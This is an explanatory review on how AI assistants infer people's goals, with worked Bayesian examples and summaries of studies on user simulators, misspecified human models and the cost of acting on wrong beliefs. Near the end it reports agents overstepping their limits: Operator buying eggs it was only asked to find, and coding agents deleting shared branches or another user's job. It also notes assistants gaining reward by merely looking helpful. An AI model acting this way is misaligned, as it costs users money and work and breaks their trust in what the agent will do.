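The choice of simulated user matters a great deal, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The study trained copies of a small language model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Some of the simulated users were language models instructed to act as a user. Another had learned from the messages of real users in WildChat, a large collection of chats with ChatGPT. The simulated user was given a goal that the assistant could not see. Two other language models,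 which could see the goal, scored each conversation.

In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement, and at each turn chose between two assistants' answers. They preferred the assistant trained with the plain role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real chats had a modest advantage over both. People preferred it to the untrained assistant in 58.1% of comparisons and to the one trained with the role-player in 57.3%.

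Testing across simulators would have predicted this. When the role-player acted as the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the other assistant scored 88.7. With a second simulator, based on real chats and not used to train either assistant, their scores were 73.0 and 82.8 respectively. Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are predictable and cooperative, while real users rephrase things confusingly and leave out information. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant gain, but a larger model did help when it was trained on real chats.

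In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) also train simulators on real chats, and have them rate each answer from 1 to 5 before replying. These ratings can replace the separate judges, which cuts the computing needed to train an assistant by more than half, with competitive results. But Naous and colleagues deliberately limit the ratings to what a real user could notice. The ratings therefore miss hidden faults in an answer, and the assistant can again gain by merely looking helpful. A judge that is given the user's goal comes closer to the shared reward of an assistance game.

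### Learning without labelled goals

AssistanceZero's goal output can learn because the simulation provides the true plan of every training house. With real people, somebody would have to supply that information. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists the need for labelled goals as a weakness of assistants that infer goals, because getting those labels requires intensive labelling or feedback from users.

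MindZero, the system of Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by rewarding a language model for proposing goals that make the observed actions likely. In the household tasks, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, does the scoring and checks whether each goal makes sense. Without that check, the model being trained could earn a high score by proposing a goal that lists every object in the home, since almost any action would fit it. Removing the check lowered the benefit to the person from 19.1% to 17.0%.

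These percentages are *speedups*, a different measure from the human actions saved in Minecraft:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{together}}} - 1$$

If a task takes 60 turns when the helper stands still and 50 when it helps, the speedup is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. Time spent walking or waiting counts too. A speedup calculated this way is larger than the percentage saved. For example, a fall from 200 to 158 is a 21% saving but a 27% speedup.

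MindZero's clearest win over larger models came in the grid-world task of joining two coloured blocks, where the changing guesses of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup at all. Three details make the result less striking:

- With eight blocks there are only 28 possible pairs, so the task tests steady and timely guessing more than it tests a large goal set.
- MindZero's instructions mentioned that the person always goes to the nearer block first, and the instructions for the other models did not.
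- The test used only 20 episodes, each run three times.

GPT-5.2 may also have had trouble reading the picture of the grid. In a separate test with two possible answers per question, it was right 50.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Gemini-3-Flash scored 68.0% and still gave no speedup, so reading the grid somewhat better wasn't enough. MindZero's smaller model scored 95.0%. During the assistance task, its guesses about the goal improved steadily, while the other models' guesses stayed poor until the person had almost finished.

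Large models did much better in the household setting, where Gemini-3-Flash came close to the best MindZero model. The scenes there were described in text, which probably helped the models understand them. A particle filter also carried the possible goals over from one step to the next, which probably helped keep the guesses stable.

Qwen3-235B, which did the scoring in MindZero's training, achieved a speedup of only 12.3% as a helper in the same household tasks. The small model trained with its scores did better, using less than a fifth of the computation. Judging whether a goal explains someone's actions seems to be easier than coming up with the right goal. But the training needs a model that is already competent. One of the small models couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on another model's mediocre answers. It ended up with a speedup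 of 4.3%.

### The cost of settling on a goal too early

In MindZero's household tests, the assistant also helped less when it committed to a goal too soon. The speedup fell by almost half when the model tracked only one guess, and by almost three quarters without the entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals.

The way the reward is calculated explains the second drop. Without the entropy term, the score is an average of how well each goal explains the actions, weighted by the probability the model gives it. An average can't be higher than its largest entry, so the best strategy is to put all the probability on the leading goal. In the small building task, after one block is placed beside the first, Bayes' rule gives the wall a probability of 0.76. Certainty about the wall would score −0.82 and the correct belief −1.23, so training would teach the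 model to be certain after a single block. The entropy term raises the correct belief's score above that of certainty.

The study with twelve people shows that poor guesses can do harm. The table gives the average number of steps for each of the four household tasks. The untrained and trained assistants use the same small model, before and after MindZero's training.

| Task | Alone | Untrained | Trained | Gemini-3-Flash |
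|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 3 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 4 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |

The untrained assistant sped people up slightly on average, but it slowed them down in two of the four tasks, adding 11 steps in the second. The trained assistant and Gemini-3-Flash shortened all four tasks.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested one of them, GPT-5.4, on planning puzzles with a fixed list of about 14 possible goals. The model saw between 10% and 100% of someone's actions and named the goal it considered most likely, or several if they tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The model only inferred goals and didn't help anyone reach them, so the test didn't measure speedup.

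With all the actions visible, GPT-5.4 was correct 79% of the time. A classical method that counts how many of each goal's essential steps have already happened reached 99%, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, reached 97%. GPT-5.4 fell behind the classical method early. When the visible share of the actions rose from 10% to 30%, GPT-5.4 cut its answer from an average of 4.6 goals to 2.0, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 37%. The classical method named just over one goal on average at both stages, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 59%.

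## How wrong assumptions about the person produce a wrong goal

Even an assistant that applies Bayes' rule perfectly can become more certain and less accurate as it sees more actions. Suppose the person wants a tower and sensibly starts with a wide base, putting four blocks in a row beside the first. In the assistant's human model, tower builders stack from the start. With beta at 1 and the same move probabilities as before, the assistant's belief changes as follows.

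| Blocks placed beside the first | Wall | Staircase | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00000007 |

The false certainty here comes from the assumption about how people build towers. The person made no mistakes, and the true goal was on the list from the start. A missing goal can cause the same false certainty, and so can a literal reading of moves meant to teach. Each "beside" move multiplies the odds of a wall against a tower by $e^2$, about 7.4, whatever the person is building. A lower beta only slows this down. At 0.25, the tower's probability would still fall to 0.07 after four such moves, and it would keep falling with each further move.

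Once the person finishes the base and starts to stack, the model doesn't rate the tower as the most likely goal until ten blocks are on top. A model that allowed for wide bases would treat the first four moves as equally likely for a wall and a tower. After those moves, it would assign probabilities of 0.61 to the wall, 0.37 to the tower and 0.03 to the staircase, and the first block on top would raise the tower to 0.79.

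With enough data, a belief over a list of possible goals converges on the one that best predicts what the person does. If the model of the person is wrong, that may not be the person's actual goal.

### What the person could have chosen

The denominator of the Boltzmann rule adds up terms for all the actions the person could have taken, so the assistant needs to know what those were. Suppose the person's remaining blocks have rounded tops and can't be stacked. "Beside" is then the only possible move and has a probability of 1 under every goal, so it gives no evidence about the goal. An assistant that doesn't know about the rounded tops will still assign a probability of 0.96 to a wall.

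*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's *choice set*, the options available to them. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the smaller, more expensive one in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

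The assistant can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a shopper who prefers low prices finds only two jars on the shelf, at \$8 and \$10, and takes the \$8 one. The assistant wrongly believes the options were \$3, \$5 and \$8. If it starts from even odds and uses a beta of 0.5 per dollar, it assigns a probability of 0.93 to the shopper preferring high prices. With the right choice set, it would assign 0.73 to the shopper preferring low prices. If the shopper made the same purchase again and the assistant made the same mistake, the probability it assigns to the wrong preference would rise to 0.995.

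Freedman and colleagues found this reversal in simulations where a person demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava. In one case, the person had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had also been available, and concluded that the person wanted to take a long route through lava.

They compared five kinds of error, with 24 tests of each. *Regret* here is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one.

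| Choice set the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases. The worst had a regret of 24.7. Only the kind of error in the last row can make the person's choice the worst option in the set the robot assumed.

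Some wrong assumptions about which options a person had do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from the true set of options as from the assumed set, and if the reverse mix-up, with the two sets swapped, is equally likely. Any loss from one mix-up then matches an equal gain from the other.

The paper suggests assuming a large choice set when in doubt, which makes a reversal less likely. But this would not help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake is to assume the person has more options than they do. It also fails in the paper's most realistic test, where the simulated person considers only routes ending at the goal square. The robot assumed a larger set and had a regret of 0.67.

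### How the person decides

People also depart from the best choice in regular ways, which the Boltzmann rule treats as random slips. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe such habits as changes to the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a situation for a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next, averaged over possible outcomes, when the person takes the best action. Changing the outcome probabilities $P$ can model a person who overestimates their control over chance events. Changing the reward $r$ can model someone who minds losses more than they enjoy gains, and lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ can model someone who cares too little about the future.

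One simulated person plans only a few steps ahead. A small reward is nearby and a larger one is beyond the planning horizon, so the person goes to the small one. An assistant using the Boltzmann rule assumes the person considered both. It concludes that the near reward can't be worth much less than the far one, and becomes more certain each time the person makes the same trip.

In randomly generated planning problems, treating such people as merely noisy often gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. Chan and colleagues measured this with *log loss*, which is $-\log$ of the probability given to the truth. In the tower example, the prior has a loss of $-\ln 0.3 = 1.2$. After four blocks of the base, the loss is 8.6, so the assistant would have done better to keep the prior.

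If the assistant assumed the right type of bias, it usually did much better than with the Boltzmann rule, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. Modeling the person as short-sighted also helped, even when the details of the short-sightedness were wrong.

If the assistant has an accurate model of a person's biases, irrational behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all four, so the assistant learned almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. The assistant's average log loss fell from 1.38 with the first driver to 0.69 with the second. These results all come from simulated people, whose biases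 the experimenters knew exactly.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer the bias and the preference together. In their main example, someone heading to a vegetarian café is tempted into a doughnut shop on the way. They model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward at delay $d$ by $1 + kd$, so a treat within reach counts for much more than the same treat an hour away.

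In three observed trips, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that accounted for temptation gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. In an experiment with 120 people, those who saw someone walk towards the café but end up with doughnuts also rated temptation as the best explanation, though they had already seen evidence that the person preferred the café.

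### What the person believes

A person searching the wrong cupboard may want something that used to be there. Suppose a cup is normally kept in the left cupboard, but someone has moved it to the right one and put plates in its place. If the person opens the left cupboard, an assistant that assumes they know where everything is will infer that they want a plate.

To avoid this mistake, the assistant has to infer the goal and the person's beliefs together:

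$$P(\theta, w \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(\theta)\,P(w)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid w, \theta)$$

Here $w$ is what the person believes about the world. These beliefs stay fixed in this simple version. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a fuller version, in which the person's beliefs change as they look around.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want a plate or a cup, and that people open the cupboard where they think the object is 90% of the time and another particular cupboard 5% of the time. The person opens the left cupboard, where the plates are now kept. An assistant that assumes the person knows about the move gives the plate a probability of 0.95. A second assistant allows a 60% chance that the person doesn't know about the move and so expects cups in the left cupboard and plates elsewhere. It gives the plate a probability of only 0.41. The person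 then closes the cupboard without taking anything. If that is 19 times as likely when they want a cup, the second assistant's probability for the cup rises to 0.96, while the first assistant's rises only to 0.51.

The test questions in *MMToM-QA* (2024) combine goals and beliefs. Someone who walks past a container without looking inside may not want what it holds, or may not know it is there. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café. They may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

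Helping based on such inferences is still difficult. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in simulated homes. In one scene, a man looks for an apple that is now in the refrigerator, and the robot should step in only once his mistake stops him from finding it. The paper's system, which keeps a separate record of what each person believes, intervened correctly 36.6% of the time and completed 14.4% of the tasks. Vision-language models without such a record intervened correctly less than 12.1% of the time and completed less than 3.8% of the tasks.

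People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A player who misunderstands the physics may steer sensibly according to that understanding and still miss. An assistant that assumes the player knows the physics will infer that the player wanted to land somewhere else.

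Reddy and colleagues' method first learns what the player thinks each control does. It then works out where the player expected the craft to go and picks the control that will actually take it there. In a study with 12 people, the learned model of the players' beliefs about the physics explained their actions better than the real physics did, and the system could use it to help them play.

Recovering a person's reward is sometimes not enough to help them. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach a safe state but has mixed up two switches. If they reward the robot for pressing the switch they believe is safe, it ends up in the unsafe state. But they would reject any reward that made the robot press the right switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there may be no single reward that gives the intended result both in the task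 as the person understands it and in reality. They propose that the robot should aim for the outcome the person expects.

### How much a small error matters

No human model will be exact, so it matters a lot whether a nearly correct model leads to inferring a nearly correct goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In both, they measure the human model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is the log of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model is perfect.

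The discouraging result is that in tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a dial, a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any assumed model, any recorded set of actions and any error limit, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit of the model's predictions in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are even the ones this person was most likely to take.

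One example is a dial that runs from 0 to 1, with a reward that depends on a number $\theta$. When $\theta$ is near 0, low settings are better, and when it is near 1, high settings are better. The person's $\theta$ is near 0, but they greatly overvalue settings very close to 1. This range is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the assumed model predicts. If the only recorded choice is a setting of 1, the assistant wrongly concludes that $\theta$ is near 1.

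This proof picks the person's quirks after the actions are recorded, so that they fall exactly on those actions. Someone with such narrow quirks would hardly ever produce that record, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. The result rules out a guarantee against large errors for every possible person, but it doesn't show that ordinary biases cause them.

The encouraging result is a limit on the average squared error:

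$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, $\pi^*$ is the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model. The limit requires the following:

- With the correct human model, exactly one reward would fit the data best.
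- Both the real behaviour and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameter. If you plot the log of an action's probability against that parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $c$.
- The error is an average over the records the person might produce, and the KL divergence is an average over the situations they actually encounter.

Log-concavity means that an action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises can't become attractive again at higher values. Hong and colleagues give a small maze that breaks this rule. Going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

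If $c$ is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.02, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most 0.08. Because the formula limits the *squared* error, a model that is 100 times as accurate guarantees a reward only 10 times as close. The model's error also has to be small to begin with, but in the wide-base example, when a person always lays the base first, the KL divergence is about 2.1 for each of those moves.

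Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. If the person misjudges how the world works, the KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ the size of the misjudgement. For short-sightedness, the corresponding limit grows in proportion to the error in the discount factor. These limits can be too loose to be useful. In their own grid experiments, with five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the number in front of $\Delta_P$ is 75,000.

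The experiments gave much better results than these limits suggest. In three grids, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engines' power or were still learning to play. The error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the model was close to the real behaviour.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. Many didn't allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the recordings and used it in place of the real players. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this program. That is encouraging, but each step blended in more of the correct model, and researchers who don't know the correct model may not improve theirs so steadily.

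### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

An assistant can't learn both a person's goals and their biases from the same behaviour without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns any reward into behaviour. The assistant sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$.

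Suppose the assistant has watched for so long that it can predict every move the person will ever make. They lay a wide base, then build upwards. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| What the person wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| A tower | They build it sensibly, base first |
| Nothing | They make these moves regardless |
| To make exactly these moves | They take whatever is rewarded at once |
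| Anything but a tower | They always do the worst thing for their goal |

For any reward, one can define a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward. More data can't help, because this is true even if the assistant knows everything the person would do.

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The explanations in the second and third rows of the table add only a short instruction to repeat the behaviour or to reward it, so they are always among the simplest.

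The last row is a worse problem for an assistant. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program, so the assistant can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the empty ones. They point out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. But if goals and habits really do produce a person's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may contain them, however intricate they are. Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short, so simplicity alone would not show which one is right.

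People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to infer a person's goals. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want already rules out the last row of the table. The temptation model of Evans and colleagues also depends on a normative assumption, because someone has to decide that buying the doughnut was a lapse and not what the person wanted.

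Observing how a person reaches a decision can also help reveal their goal. In a poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. She makes the same call either way, but she works out the odds in the first case and reads his manner in the second. An observer still has to know what the steps in her reasoning mean to use that difference.

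### What more observation can repair

Whether further watching helps depends on the error and on what the assistant gets to see.

| Source of error | More of the same behaviour | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, correctly modelled | Corrects it | – |
| An outdated belief about where things are | Often corrects it, once the person finds out | A record of what the person has seen |
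| An option the person didn't notice | Makes it firmer | A choice where they clearly see every option |
| Short-sighted planning | Makes it firmer | The same rewards at different distances |
| An unusual way of building | Makes it firmer at first | Earlier work with a known goal |
| No assumptions about rationality | Changes nothing | An assumption from outside the data |

A model can fit a person's behaviour well and still be wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers people who steer around obstacles with limited attention. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that these people notice everything, so it may match their behaviour by adding a reward for crossing patches of ice. The assistant would then predict the person well in familiar places but be wrong about what they want.

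An assistant can partly correct for a person still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries out film genres before settling on thrillers. If the assistant assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best by copying their latest choice, but it can't learn how much better that option is, however long it watches. It can learn that too if it can also assume that the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann rule with a known beta. With a beta of 1, someone who picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time values thrillers one unit more.

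Watching someone in varied environments often helps more than watching them repeatedly in the same one. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing a person in environments that work in sufficiently different ways can guarantee that the inferred reward carries over to new environments, even if the data don't determine the reward completely. But the assistant still needs the right model of how the person chooses. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain no matter how many environments the assistant sees.

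The most direct remedy is to watch people pursue goals the assistant already knows. Reddy and colleagues used this method to learn what their players believed about the physics. They recommend using several tasks, because behaviour on a single task could be explained by assuming the player believes every control leads straight to the target. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the person.

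In the building task, the assistant could keep a record of finished structures and how each one began. If this person's earlier towers all started with a row of four blocks, the assistant would learn that this start fits a tower as well as a wall. After seeing four blocks in a row, it would then give the tower a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.0002. The record would have to include the person's own towers, or those of people who build the same way, and someone would have to confirm that each finished structure was what its builder wanted.

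## What acting on a wrong belief costs, and how to limit it

A wrong belief does no harm until the assistant acts on it. Suppose an action brings a gain of $G$ if the assistant has the goal right and a loss of $L$ if it has the goal wrong, while doing nothing brings neither. If $p$ is the assistant's belief in the goal, the expected value of acting is

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

In the building task, after the person puts one block beside the first, the assistant believes with probability $p = 0.76$ that the person is building a wall. Let the gain from extending the wall be $G = 10$ and the loss from having to correct a misplaced block be $L = 6$. The expected value of adding a block is $0.76 \times 10 - 0.24 \times 6$, about 6.2, so the assistant should add one. If the assistant glues its blocks down and a misplaced one ruins the structure, $L$ is 100 and the expected value is about −16. Adding a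 block has positive expected value only when $p$ is above $L/(G+L)$, which is 0.38 for the loose block and 0.91 for the glued one.

The formula uses the assistant's belief, which may be badly wrong. When the person laid a wide base for a tower, the flawed model of the person gave a wall a probability of 0.96 after four blocks, which makes even gluing a block seem worth 5.6. With a model that allowed for wide bases, the probability was 0.61, which makes gluing worth about −33. Reducing $L$ limits the damage with either model, even if no one has noticed that the model is wrong.

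### What wrong help costs in practice

Acting on a wrong belief most often wastes effort. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. A language model picked out 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. For example, one developer asked for pagination (separate pages to click through), and the agent built a page that keeps scrolling. In 44% of these misreadings, the request had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess.

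Across all 16,118 episodes, including those with other causes, the only harm in 90.5% was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. These shares are approximate because the language model's severity ratings matched the experts' ratings only 64% of the time.

Rare damage can still account for much of the total time developers lose. If each effort-only episode took five minutes of a developer's time, together they would take about 1,200 hours. The 11 severe episodes would match that if each took about 110 hours, nearly three working weeks.

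Interruption also takes time, as users of the Casper robot arm found when they had to override its wrong guesses. And someone has to notice the mistake. Of the fixes in Tang and colleagues' logs, 91% followed an objection from the developer, and 3% were the agent correcting itself. But Tang and colleagues found their episodes by looking for objections, so their data leave out any mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained.

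A small misreading can cause a real loss. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to his account in the NZ Herald, Operator found eggs for \$5.99 on a site with a \$20 minimum order, then moved to another site and bought a dozen for \$13.19, although he had only asked it to find them. With delivery, fees and a tip, the total came to \$31.43, according to the AI Incident Database.

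OpenAI said that Operator should have asked Fowler to confirm and had fallen short of its safeguards, so the misreading caused a loss only because a second protection also failed. Fowler had also given Operator more power than he realised, because his credit cards were saved in the shopping accounts he logged it into.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two incidents from the internal log of the AI company Anthropic. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

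In both incidents, the agent had a reasonable guess about the goal. Listing the branches or jobs would have been useful under every reading of the request and would have done almost no harm if the guess was wrong, whereas deletion was useful under only one reading and had a large $L$.

### When the person adapts to the mistake

Acting on a wrong guess can also prevent an assistant from getting the evidence that would correct it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) found this in a simulated grid where an assistant moves heavy blocks out of a person's way. An assistant that misjudged the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The simulated person then walked to the nearest free square and waited there. Because the person had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more and left the block in place for the rest of the trial.

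A real person would probably do something other than wait, which could mislead the assistant further. Suppose the person at the building table wants a tower. They put one block beside the first as a base and then stack one on top. With beta at 1, the assistant now assigns probabilities of 0.39 to a wall, 0.37 to a staircase and 0.24 to a tower. If it acts on the most probable goal, the wall, it takes the stacked block down. The person sees that stacking is pointless and puts the next two blocks at the side, hoping to stack later.

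The assistant treats these two moves as free choices, so its belief that the person wants a wall rises to 0.76 and its belief that they want a tower drops to 0.01. It is now more likely to take down the next stacked block, which gives the person even less reason to stack. The person's goal never changed, but the assistant has mistaken their adaptation for a preference.

Leaving the assistant's moves out of the likelihood, as CLIPS does, doesn't prevent this, because the false evidence comes from the person's moves, which the assistant has influenced. The human model has to include the person's expectation that the assistant will remove a stacked block. If that expectation makes "beside" the only sensible move under every goal, the two moves give no information about the goal, and the belief stays at 0.39, 0.24 and 0.37.

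Such adaptation is hard to find in records of real use. Tang and colleagues could detect a problem only if the developer objected in the chat. A developer who quietly accepted the scrolling page, or rewrote it by hand, would look satisfied in the logs. An assistant that learned from them could wrongly conclude that people who ask for pagination like scrolling.

### Help that the person can ignore

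A wrong guess does no harm if the person can ignore the help without losing anything. Fern and Tadepalli studied this situation with a model they call a *helper action MDP*. For every move the person could make, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening a door the person would otherwise have to open. The assistant offers one of these actions before each move. If the matching move suits the person's goal, the person makes it and the pair earns 1 point. Otherwise the person makes a different move and loses nothing.

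The model assumes that the person is competent without help, always accepts useful help and never suffers from useless help. Autocomplete comes close to meeting these assumptions, as does a program that suggests folders when someone saves a file.

Fern and Tadepalli give the assistant a simple greedy rule, which looks only one move ahead:

1. Keep every goal that is consistent with all the person's moves so far, and drop the others.
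2. For each possible helper action, add up the prior probabilities of the remaining goals that it suits.
3. Offer the action with the highest total.

In the building task, "beside" suits a wall or a staircase, which have a total probability of 0.7, and "on top" suits a tower or a staircase, which total 0.5. The assistant therefore offers "beside". Someone who wants a tower rejects the offer and puts the block on top. Someone building a staircase would have accepted, so the tower is the only goal left and the assistant makes no more mistakes. It averages 0.3 mistakes over the whole task.

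An assistant that knew the goal would never have an offer rejected, so the greedy rule's *regret*, the reward it loses by not knowing the goal, equals the number of rejected offers. Fern and Tadepalli prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le H(P_0) = \sum_{\theta} P_0(\theta)\log_2\frac{1}{P_0(\theta)}$$

Here $H(P_0)$ is the *entropy* of the prior, which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. It is zero when the assistant knows the goal and largest when all goals are equally likely. For the three structures it is 1.49, well above the 0.3 mistakes in the example. With 1,000 equally likely goals, it is just under 10, no matter how many moves the task takes.

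The proof shows that every rejection removes at least half of the remaining prior probability. If the rejected offer suited goals that make up at least half of it, the rejection rules out all those goals, because a person with any of them would have accepted. If the offer suited less than half, the action the person took instead also suits less than half, because the assistant offered the action that suited the most. Only the goals suited by the person's action remain. After $n$ rejections, at most $2^{-n}$ of the prior is left. The true goal is always part of what is left, so $n$ can't exceed $\log_2(1/P_0(\theta))$. Averaging this limit over the goals gives the entropy.

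Finding the best strategy is still PSPACE-complete in this model, so a guarantee for the simple greedy rule is useful. In some tasks, no assistant can average fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2|\Theta|$ rejections, so the greedy rule's guarantee is close to the best possible.

If the assistant starts with a wrong prior $P'$, the bound on regret grows by the KL divergence from $P_0$ to $P'$. This extra term is infinite if $P'$ gives zero probability to a goal the person might have, such as the arch, so the guarantee becomes worthless. The proof also assumes that the person never makes a move that doesn't suit their goal, because one such mistake can make the assistant rule out the true goal permanently.

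The guarantee limits the number of mistakes, not their size. Suppose a wall and a tower are equally likely, and the assistant has to glue down the next block. The entropy is 1, so the assistant makes at most one mistake. But the loss from that mistake could be 100 or a million with the same entropy, so no formula based on entropy alone can limit it. The proof also fails at an earlier step. After rejecting an offer, the person makes the move they wanted, which reveals something about the goal, but after a block is glued, their next move may be an attempt to repair the damage.

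In their later journal article, Fern and colleagues extended the greedy rule to problems where help can do harm. Besides the door-opening study, they tested their approach in another game-like setting and on the task of finding folders on a computer. It substantially reduced people's effort there too.

### Useful under several goals, and easy to undo

When the person can't ignore the help, the assistant can still look for an action that is useful whatever the goal is. CLIPS did this when it opened the door that led to both gems. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a household helper that looks for such actions and tested it in a challenge called *Online Watch-And-Help*. In a simulated home, the helper watches someone set a table, fill a dishwasher, stock a fridge, prepare a meal or fetch snacks. It doesn't know which objects the person needs, how many, or where they should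 go. There are 661 possible goals.

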